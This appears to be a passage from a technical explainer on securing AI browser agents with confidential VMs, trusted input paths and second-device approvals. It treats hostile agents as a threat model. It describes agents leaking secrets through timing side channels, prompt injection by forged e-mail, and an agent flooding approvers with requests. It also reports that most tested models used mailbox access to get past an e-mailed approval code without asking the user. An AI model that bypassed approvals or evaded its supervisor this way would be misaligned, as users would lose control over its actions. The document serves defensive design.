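Popcorn protects a remote browser, but the harness and the model usually run elsewhere. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for phones and other personal devices that puts the agent's software, its language model and any connected applications into separate confidential VMs on the same device. The system uses Arm CCA because it can protect several large guests at once, unlike older Arm technology designed for small programs from the manufacturer. Arm CCA also removes a hypervisor of roughly 300,000 lines of code from the trusted computing base and relies instead on about 27,000 lines in the Realm Management Monitor.

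The system starts in this order:

1. The device loads a publicly available software image into each protected VM.
2. Each VM opens an encrypted connection to the company that owns its contents and sends an attestation report.
3. If the report is acceptable, the company sends its secret material, such as the model or the agent's instructions.
4. The VMs verify each other and set up shared memory that the host cannot read.
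5. An ordinary app on the device passes the user's requests to the agent's VM.

AgenTEE mainly protects these companies from the device's owner and from each other. It assumes that users trust their own devices, including the ordinary operating system that receives their input. A malicious program that controls the kernel could therefore read or change a request in step 5. AgenTEE would keep such a program out of the agent's memory, but the program could still send the agent a request to cancel the traveller's flight.

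No commercial processor with Arm CCA was available, so the researchers used a Radxa Rock 5B development board with software that imitates the missing features. They ran a chatbot and a trip planner, each with two small language models, and compared AgenTEE with the same components running as ordinary processes. End-to-end overhead stayed below 5.15%. In the case with the largest percentage increase, the chatbot's median answer time rose from 93.45 to 98.25 seconds.

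The percentage is small because the model spent over a minute computing on the board's slow main processor, while the VMs exchanged only short messages. A browser constantly fetches data, draws pages and responds to input, so its overhead could be quite different. The tests also covered only the exchange between agent and model, not the third-party applications.

### Airlock: a hostile agent on a hostile host

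AgenTEE does not consider an agent that turns against its user. Airlock, from some of the same researchers at Imperial College London together with Microsoft, is designed for that case. It runs the agent in one confidential VM and the supervisor, which enforces the user's rules, in another. The design assumes that the agent's VM and the host are both hostile and may cooperate.

The separation matters because putting agent and supervisor in one confidential VM protects both from the host but leaves the supervisor exposed to the agent. In Airlock, the agent's VM has no usable disk or network card of its own. It has only a virtual file system and a message channel, which both lead to the supervisor's VM. When the agent opens a web connection, the request takes this route:

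1. A small program in the agent's VM catches the request and sends it through the channel.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
3. If the rules allow it, the supervisor records the connection in a log outside the device.
4. It opens the connection from its own network card. If the request contains a placeholder for a secret key, the supervisor inserts the real key.

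An attacker who takes over the agent's kernel can bypass the program in step 1 but has no other network device. Before the agent starts, firmware removes the memory that the agent's VM would normally share with the host, and neither the VM nor the host can restore it. File access works similarly, with the supervisor's VM checking each request.

The two VMs also have to notify each other when a message is ready. Normally these signals pass through the host, which can observe or forge them. Abdollahi and colleagues changed the Realm Management Monitor to deliver them directly, which is more private and was also faster in the tests.

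The speed tests ran on a Radxa Rock 5B+ board, again with software imitating Arm CCA, and the functional tests ran in a separate emulator. The speed results give a rough idea of the delays, but the board lacks the hardware checks that the security depends on.

| Measurement | Comparison system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two confidential VMs (median) | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
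| 64-byte message and echo (median) | 35.3 microseconds, within one VM | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256 KB message and echo (median) | 171.8 microseconds, within one VM | 374.5 microseconds |
| Complete agent task (mean) | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Part of the task excluding the model and remote services (mean) | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |

The message channel lost 51–70% of its throughput on bulk transfers but still carried at least 4.1 gigabits per second, more than most home internet connections. File operations slowed by at most 14% in most tests. The exception was a program that forced every small write onto the disk before continuing, where the typical delay rose to 2.5 times what it had been.

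The 12 complete tasks, each repeated six times, came from a benchmark for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They took only 7% longer overall, because waiting for the model took up most of the time in both setups. This figure is approximate because the researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct, and the number of steps varied between runs.

The outside log adds a further delay because each new HTTPS connection waits an average of 259 milliseconds for Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, to store its record. With about 15 connections per task, that came to 3.8 seconds. An attacker who later takes over the supervisor's VM cannot erase the connections already recorded. A booking website could also use the log and the attestation to verify that a request came from an agent under known rules. This could help the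 traveller's airline distinguish her agent from the game, but only if the airline wrote the software to check it.

### What a browser would add

Neither research system has protected a browser. Airlock's benchmark included some browsing, but the researchers counted it as a remote service and separated it from the local work they wanted to measure.

Logins would cause the most trouble. As with Tracekit Box, placeholders work for fixed API keys, but the airline's session token would end up in the agent's VM unless the supervisor also managed cookies. An attacker who took over that VM could use the token with the airline, because the policy has to allow requests to the airline. If the supervisor managed the cookies, it would need to decrypt the browser's traffic and handle complicated input from hostile websites. A bug in that code could give one of those websites control of the supervisor.

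Airlock provides files and messages but no display or keyboard, so a person who wanted to take over the browser would need a viewer like Popcorn's, with encryption that ends inside the protected VM. For now, the browser would also have to render pages in software. Arm plans extensions that would let a confidential VM safely use a graphics processor or network card, but the device would then become part of the trusted computing base.

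The outside log would probably slow browsing more than it slowed Airlock's tasks. The browser makes many of a page's connections at the same time, so their delays overlap, but a page that loads one script to find the next would be delayed repeatedly. The 2 GB of memory given to the agent's VM on the test board would also be tight for a modern browser with several tabs.

### Attacks that confidential computing leaves open

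Prompt injection works the same way in protected memory, so a forged e-mail can still lead an agent to make the wrong booking. Reclaim Protocol acknowledges that a valid proof does not show that an agent will behave correctly or that credentials cannot leak elsewhere.

Protection also ends when data goes to an unprotected service. If the harness sends the text of the traveller's mailbox to an ordinary model server, the server's operator can read it. Forough and colleagues describe NVIDIA's H100 graphics processors, which extend protected memory to the hardware that runs large models. A model provider can use these processors, but the user needs separate evidence that the provider's system is protected. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that combines these parts into a complete protected agent.

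Confidential computing does not make bugs inside the guest less dangerous. Attestation describes what the guest loaded, so an attacker who takes over the guest afterwards may still have a valid report. The FOSDEM talk *Confidential Containers and the Pitfalls of Runtime Attestation* describes "Evidence Factory" attacks, in which someone gains extra privileges in a widely used guest image and misuses its genuine evidence. Shared images are simpler to approve, but their evidence is useful to more attackers.

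The trusted firmware can have flaws too. Weerasena and colleagues cite a Google security review of Intel TDX that examined 81 possible attack routes and confirmed 10 flaws. The findings led to improvements, and they show why a verifier should reject outdated firmware.

A hostile host can stop the guest, and the browser inside it, at any time because it controls the processor time and usually the network. If it does so after the agent has cancelled the Thursday flight but before the agent has booked Friday, the traveller may end up with no flight. Airlock explicitly offers no protection against this. An airline can help by making the change a single operation that either succeeds completely or leaves the booking unchanged.

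The host can also learn from side channels, which reveal information through timing, memory use or similar traces. Even when traffic is encrypted, its size and timing may suggest which page the agent is reading. Airlock hides its signals and messages but not every interaction with the host. A malicious agent working with the host could encode a secret in the timing of its requests to a virtual device, or in the values it sends. Removing all such channels is very hard because the agent and the host share a processor.

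### Attacks on the memory bus

Physical attacks target the memory bus, the connection between the processor and its memory modules. The processor encrypts data before sending it over the bus, but on many current servers the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. Someone who records the traffic can recognize repeated values and sometimes deduce a secret from them.

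Three attacks published in autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *Battering RAM* used about $50 of parts to secretly redirect memory accesses on DDR4 servers, which exposed data in SGX enclaves and defeated SEV-SNP's attestation. *WireTap* recorded DDR4 traffic and recovered a key that an SGX machine used to sign attestation reports. *TEE.fail* used a similar attack on newer DDR5 servers for under $1,000 and affected both TDX and SEV-SNP.

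Intel and AMD replied that these products don't cover physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. AgenTEE and Airlock also exclude these attacks. The companies' position is consistent with their documentation but uncomfortable for cloud customers, many of whom pay for confidential computing because they don't want to rely on the people who run the data center.

An attacker who steals a signing key from one machine can use it to sign a false report for an unprotected computer elsewhere. The report would have a valid signature, the right nonce and an approved measurement, so the traveller's program would release her token. To prevent this, she needs evidence of where the machine is and who runs it, as well as which chip it contains.

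Such evidence is still scarce. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement by the operator for TDX or SEV-SNP. Outsiders also cannot rebuild Google's virtual machine firmware to check its measurement, because Google builds it with its own tools. The post describes an alternative called Proof of Cloud, in which separate witnesses vouch that a machine belongs to a particular cloud. This makes a forged report harder to pass off as coming from a data centre, but it adds the witnesses to the trusted computing base and does not stop a data centre employee from fitting an interposer.

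## Protected input and display on a compromised computer

Suppose the game controls the kernel of the traveller's laptop, and she types her airline password into a browser that runs in protected memory. Her keystrokes and the images the browser displays still pass through the kernel, so the game can read the password and alter the images without accessing the protected memory.

The missing part is a trusted path, which connects a person to a protected program without letting the operating system read or change what passes between them. It has to cover output as well as input, because a false display can trick a person into typing in the wrong place. For example, if the game swaps the "username" and "password" labels on the login page, the traveller types her password into the username field, which the website may protect much less carefully.

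### How Fidelius works

Eskandarian, Cogan and colleagues (2018) built *Fidelius*, a trusted path for web pages, and presented it at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their attacker controls the browser, the operating system and the network, and can read and change unprotected memory, intercept traffic to the keyboard and screen, and interrupt the protected code at any time. The trusted components are the processor, the website's server, the keyboard, the screen and two small add-on devices, one between the keyboard and the computer and the other between the computer and the screen.

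The researchers' enclave contains only a small program that manages form fields, runs selected scripts and communicates with one website. They decided against running a whole browser in the enclave because any bug in the browser could then let malware in. The program has 8,450 lines of code, excluding the code on the two devices, compared with 18.8 million in the Chrome project at the time.

With Fidelius, the traveller would log in as follows:

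1. The airline marks its login form as secure and signs it, so malware cannot alter the form unnoticed.
2. The browser starts the enclave, which uses attestation to show the airline what code it runs. The enclave also verifies the airline's identity and the form's signature, and agrees on an encryption key with the airline.
3. The traveller clicks on the password field. The browser reports the click to the enclave, which switches both devices to trusted mode, and a light on each device comes on.
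4. The keyboard device encrypts her keystrokes before they enter the computer. It sends encrypted values at a constant rate, and most of them mean "no key pressed", because the rhythm of typing can reveal what someone types.
5. The enclave decrypts the keystrokes, draws the updated field and sends an encrypted image to the display device.
6. The display device decrypts this image and lays it over the ordinary picture on the way to the screen. A program that takes a screenshot on the computer doesn't capture the protected fields.
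7. When the traveller submits the form, the enclave encrypts the contents for the airline, and the ordinary browser sends them.

In trusted mode, a strip at the bottom of the screen shows the website's address and the name of the current field. The operating system can't draw there, so the traveller can detect swapped labels if she reads the strip.

The compromised browser still influences when trusted mode starts and ends. It could switch the mode off for a fraction of a second to catch a few keystrokes, so the devices wait briefly before leaving trusted mode, which gives the user time to notice the light go out. Each encrypted message contains a counter and the website's name, so malware can't replay it or send it to another website's enclave.

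This requires the devices and the enclave to share keys. The user could set up the keys on a new computer before any malware arrives, or the devices and the enclave could attest to each other. Eskandarian and colleagues exchanged the keys by hand in their prototype and did not build the server's part.

The prototype used a small Intel computer and two Raspberry Pi boards. In a login form, a keystroke took 201.8 milliseconds to appear, not counting the transfers between the computer and the devices. That was 2.8 times faster than the newest Kindle, but a fast typist would probably notice the delay on a laptop.

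Most of the delay came from how the display board combined the two pictures, and better hardware could reduce it. Without the display, the delay was 10.59 milliseconds, compared with 141 for Bumpy, an earlier system that protected typing but didn't show the user what they had typed. Fidelius added 35.3 milliseconds to the loading time of a login page, excluding attestation.

### What Fidelius leaves exposed

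Fidelius relies on users not to type secrets when its indicator lights are off. The paper acknowledges earlier studies in which users often ignored such indicators, and it leaves a better interface to future work.

The exposed session token is a bigger gap for an agent. Fidelius protects what the user types and gives the enclave its own storage, but ordinary cookies remain in the compromised browser. Eskandarian and colleagues say they could easily extend the protected storage to cookies. Without that extension, the game could still steal the token that the airline sends back, even though the traveller's password is protected.

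The mouse is also unprotected. The browser tells the enclave when the user clicks "Submit", so a compromised browser could presumably report a click that never happened. If the traveller were entering a payment of 500, the game might submit the form after only "50" had been typed. The researchers don't discuss this attack. A server can also undo the protection by sending a secret back in an ordinary part of the page.

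By 2018, side-channel attacks had extracted secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves, and the researchers considered SGX, as it then stood, not secure enough for Fidelius. They expected Intel to fix it. Intel issued fixes, but it also dropped SGX from its PC processors, starting with 11th-generation Core chips, and kept it for servers. The published prototype therefore can't run on a new Intel laptop. Another kind of enclave could replace SGX, such as the hypervisor-based enclaves in Windows.

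### Hypervisors and external devices

*Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers* (Zhou, Gligor and colleagues, 2012) describes a small hypervisor that runs beneath the operating system. The hypervisor temporarily reserves a device such as the keyboard for a protected program, which has its own driver, and blocks the operating system from using it. The user checks with a separate handheld device that the right hypervisor is running.

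This works with an ordinary keyboard and screen, but fails if an attacker takes over the hypervisor. For that reason, Eskandarian and colleagues rejected SGXIO, a later design that combined a hypervisor with SGX. The hardware behind the 2012 design has lasted better than SGX on PCs, since virtualization support and security chips are now standard. However, Windows often runs its own hypervisor, so the design's hypervisor would have to run beneath it or replace it.

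ProtectIOn (Dhar, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) puts the check in a device between the computer and the screen. The check doesn't depend on an enclave in the computer's processor, so the loss of SGX on PCs did not affect it.

ProtectIOn and Fidelius both use devices that must be placed on the cables connecting a computer to its keyboard and screen. The traveller's laptop has a built-in keyboard and screen, so she would have to attach external ones or buy a laptop with the protection built in. Someone who wants an agent to save her time is unlikely to do either.

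### Commands that need no keyboard

A trusted path is difficult mainly because people can't encrypt what they type. A harness can. If the harness and browser both run in protected memory, an agent's commands could travel as follows:

1. The harness and browser check each other's attestation and agree on a key that the kernel can't read.
2. The harness encrypts each command and adds a counter.
3. The browser rejects any command that someone has forged, altered or repeated.
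4. The browser returns the page's text, or an image that it has drawn itself, over the same channel.

This arrangement is inferred from systems that protect other kinds of programs, such as AgenTEE, whose protected virtual machines verify each other before exchanging messages. It needs no encrypting keyboard or screen overlay, and it doesn't depend on the user noticing an indicator light. The kernel still carries the encrypted messages and can delay or discard them, but it can't change their contents.

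The protection works only if the browser accepts commands from the harness alone. The browser would have to ignore ordinary mouse and keyboard input and close its control port to other programs. The harness also has to run in protected memory, because a kernel that can read the harness's key can send valid commands.

Fidelius could leave most of the browser outside its enclave because it protected only a few form fields. An agent reads whole pages and uses a logged-in session, so the whole browser has to go inside, and the researchers' objection about browser bugs applies. Running the harness in a separate confidential VM would limit the damage from an exploited bug. An attacker who took over the browser could misuse the airline session and feed false pages to the harness, but could not directly read the harness's other secrets.

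### Why approval requires another device

The traveller's instruction still has to reach the harness. If she types it on the compromised laptop, the game can replace "Friday" with "Sunday", and the harness will then send correctly encrypted commands for the wrong flight. The same risk applies to her passwords and her approvals of the agent's actions.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) proves that better software on the laptop cannot protect approvals once the agent has taken over the machine. In its model, everything between the person and the service passes through the compromised computer, and the person and the service share no secret beforehand. Under these conditions, any system that accepts genuine approvals will also accept forged ones.

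The attacker sees every message that reaches the person and can send anything the person could send. The attacker can therefore work out what an approval would look like and send it, even if the person has refused.

A trusted device outside the attacker's reach can solve the problem, but it has to meet two conditions:

- Either the device can show the person something that the attacker cannot read, or the person can send the device something that the attacker cannot forge.
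- Either the service can send the device something that the attacker cannot read, or the device can send the service something that the attacker cannot forge.

For instance, a device with a private screen could display "Move flight from Thursday to Friday" and a random code. The traveller types the code into her laptop only if she agrees. The game can then read the code, but the code is valid only for that change.

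The second condition usually requires attestation. When the traveller registers her device, the airline needs evidence that the device created the key. Otherwise, the game could register its own key.

Breckenridge and colleagues compared existing devices and apps with these conditions:

| Device or method | Does it secure approvals on a compromised computer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a device that banks issue to customers | Yes | It has its own screen and button, and a key that the user cannot copy |
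| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | It has its own screen and buttons, and can prove where it created its key |
| Ledger wallet with a key based on the user's recovery phrase | Only if the user doesn't share the key | The user can copy the key and give it to the agent |
| FIDO2 security key | No | It has no screen, so the user's touch doesn't show which action she approved |
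| Phone app that asks the user to approve a login | No | The service has no proof that the genuine app holds the key |
| Codes from an authenticator app, text message or e-mail | No | The code does not identify an action, and an attacker can pass it on |

A security key is good at stopping a fake website from using a login, but the traveller has to look at her laptop to see what she is approving, so the game can show her a harmless request while sending the key a different one to sign.

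E-mailed codes are especially weak for the traveller because her agent can read her mailbox. Breckenridge and colleagues tested ten models with a cryptocurrency wallet that required an e-mailed code to raise a spending limit. When the models also had access to the mailbox, most of them got past this check without asking the user, even though no attacker was involved. The wallet's provider has since warned customers against giving an agent access to both the wallet and the mailbox.

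### Using a phone as the trusted device

Breckenridge and colleagues also built Countersign, a prototype that uses an ordinary phone. When the traveller registers the phone, the airline checks that the app is genuine and that the phone's secure hardware holds the signing key. For each approval, the app shows the action on the phone, and the traveller confirms it with her fingerprint or face. The phone then signs the exact message, and the airline verifies the signature before making the change.

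A phone's fingerprint reader sends its result to secure hardware, so an app can't fake that result the way it might fake a tap on the screen. This matters because some phone agents use accessibility features that can read other apps and press their buttons.

Countersign still needs an uncompromised operating system on the phone to show the right message. On Android, the service can request a new check of the phone with each approval, but this check may miss an attacker who took over the kernel after the phone last started. Apple's attestation does not show whether an iPhone has been jailbroken. On an iPhone, the service also relies on the app, rather than the attested hardware policy, to confirm that a fingerprint is required, so it has to trust the app and the operating system for longer.

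Android once had a stronger option, Android Protected Confirmation, in which secure hardware drew the message itself and signed it together with a record of what it had displayed. In 2018, Eskandarian and colleagues called this a promising first step for phones. Android's developers have since deprecated it because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain. This is unfortunate, because agents now give apps a much better reason to use it.

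### Showing the action that will happen

A secure device helps only if it accurately describes what the agent is doing. If the agent writes the description, it can tell the traveller that it is changing a flight while it asks the airline to cancel it.

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built a gateway on a separate computer. The gateway receives the agent's proposed action and writes its own description from the action's actual details, such as the recipient and the amount. The user's phone signs a fingerprint of those details with a passkey, a login key stored on the phone. The gateway then carries out its stored copy of the action, so the agent can't change the action after the user approves it.

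In a test of the descriptions, 15 language models acted as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's account, and 98% when they saw the gateway's description. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained obvious placeholder text. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how often people would notice an attack.

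In these tests, the phone gave no measurable advantage over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. Kodathala and colleagues never let the attacker control the computer's display, so the result doesn't contradict the proof by Breckenridge and colleagues. It suggests that an accurate description provides most of the benefit against a misled agent, while the second device becomes essential once the attacker controls the kernel.

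The passkey signs the fingerprint of the action but does not display the action, so the user has to trust the page that the gateway sends to her phone. An attacker who had taken over the gateway could show her one action and obtain her signature for another.

Confirming a browser agent's actions is also difficult because a request to approve "click element a51" would mean nothing to the traveller. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes that the software carrying out the action first work out its effect, including the target, recipient and amount, and build the confirmation from that. The confirmation appears in a process that the web page cannot reach. This protects against a hostile page, but if the laptop's kernel is compromised, the confirmation would have to appear on another device. The paper's evaluation also used a simulated person.

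The airline can best describe the effect, because its server makes the change. It could send the old and new flights to the traveller's phone and wait for her signature, which would protect her even if both the agent and the laptop were hostile. But the airline would have to build this, and few websites will for small changes. If the airline doesn't, a supervisor in a separate confidential VM, like the one in Airlock, could hold back the request until her phone had signed it. The supervisor would have to interpret the airline's requests well enough to describe them correctly.

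Too many requests would weaken either arrangement. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that flooded a simulated person with requests obtained a harmful approval in 45–60% of attempts, despite limits on how many it could send. The traveller's phone should therefore ask her to approve the final booking, not every click.

If she trusts her phone enough to approve the booking there, she could also use it to instruct the agent and log in to the remote browser. That would keep the compromised laptop out of the task, which is probably simpler than building a trusted path through it.
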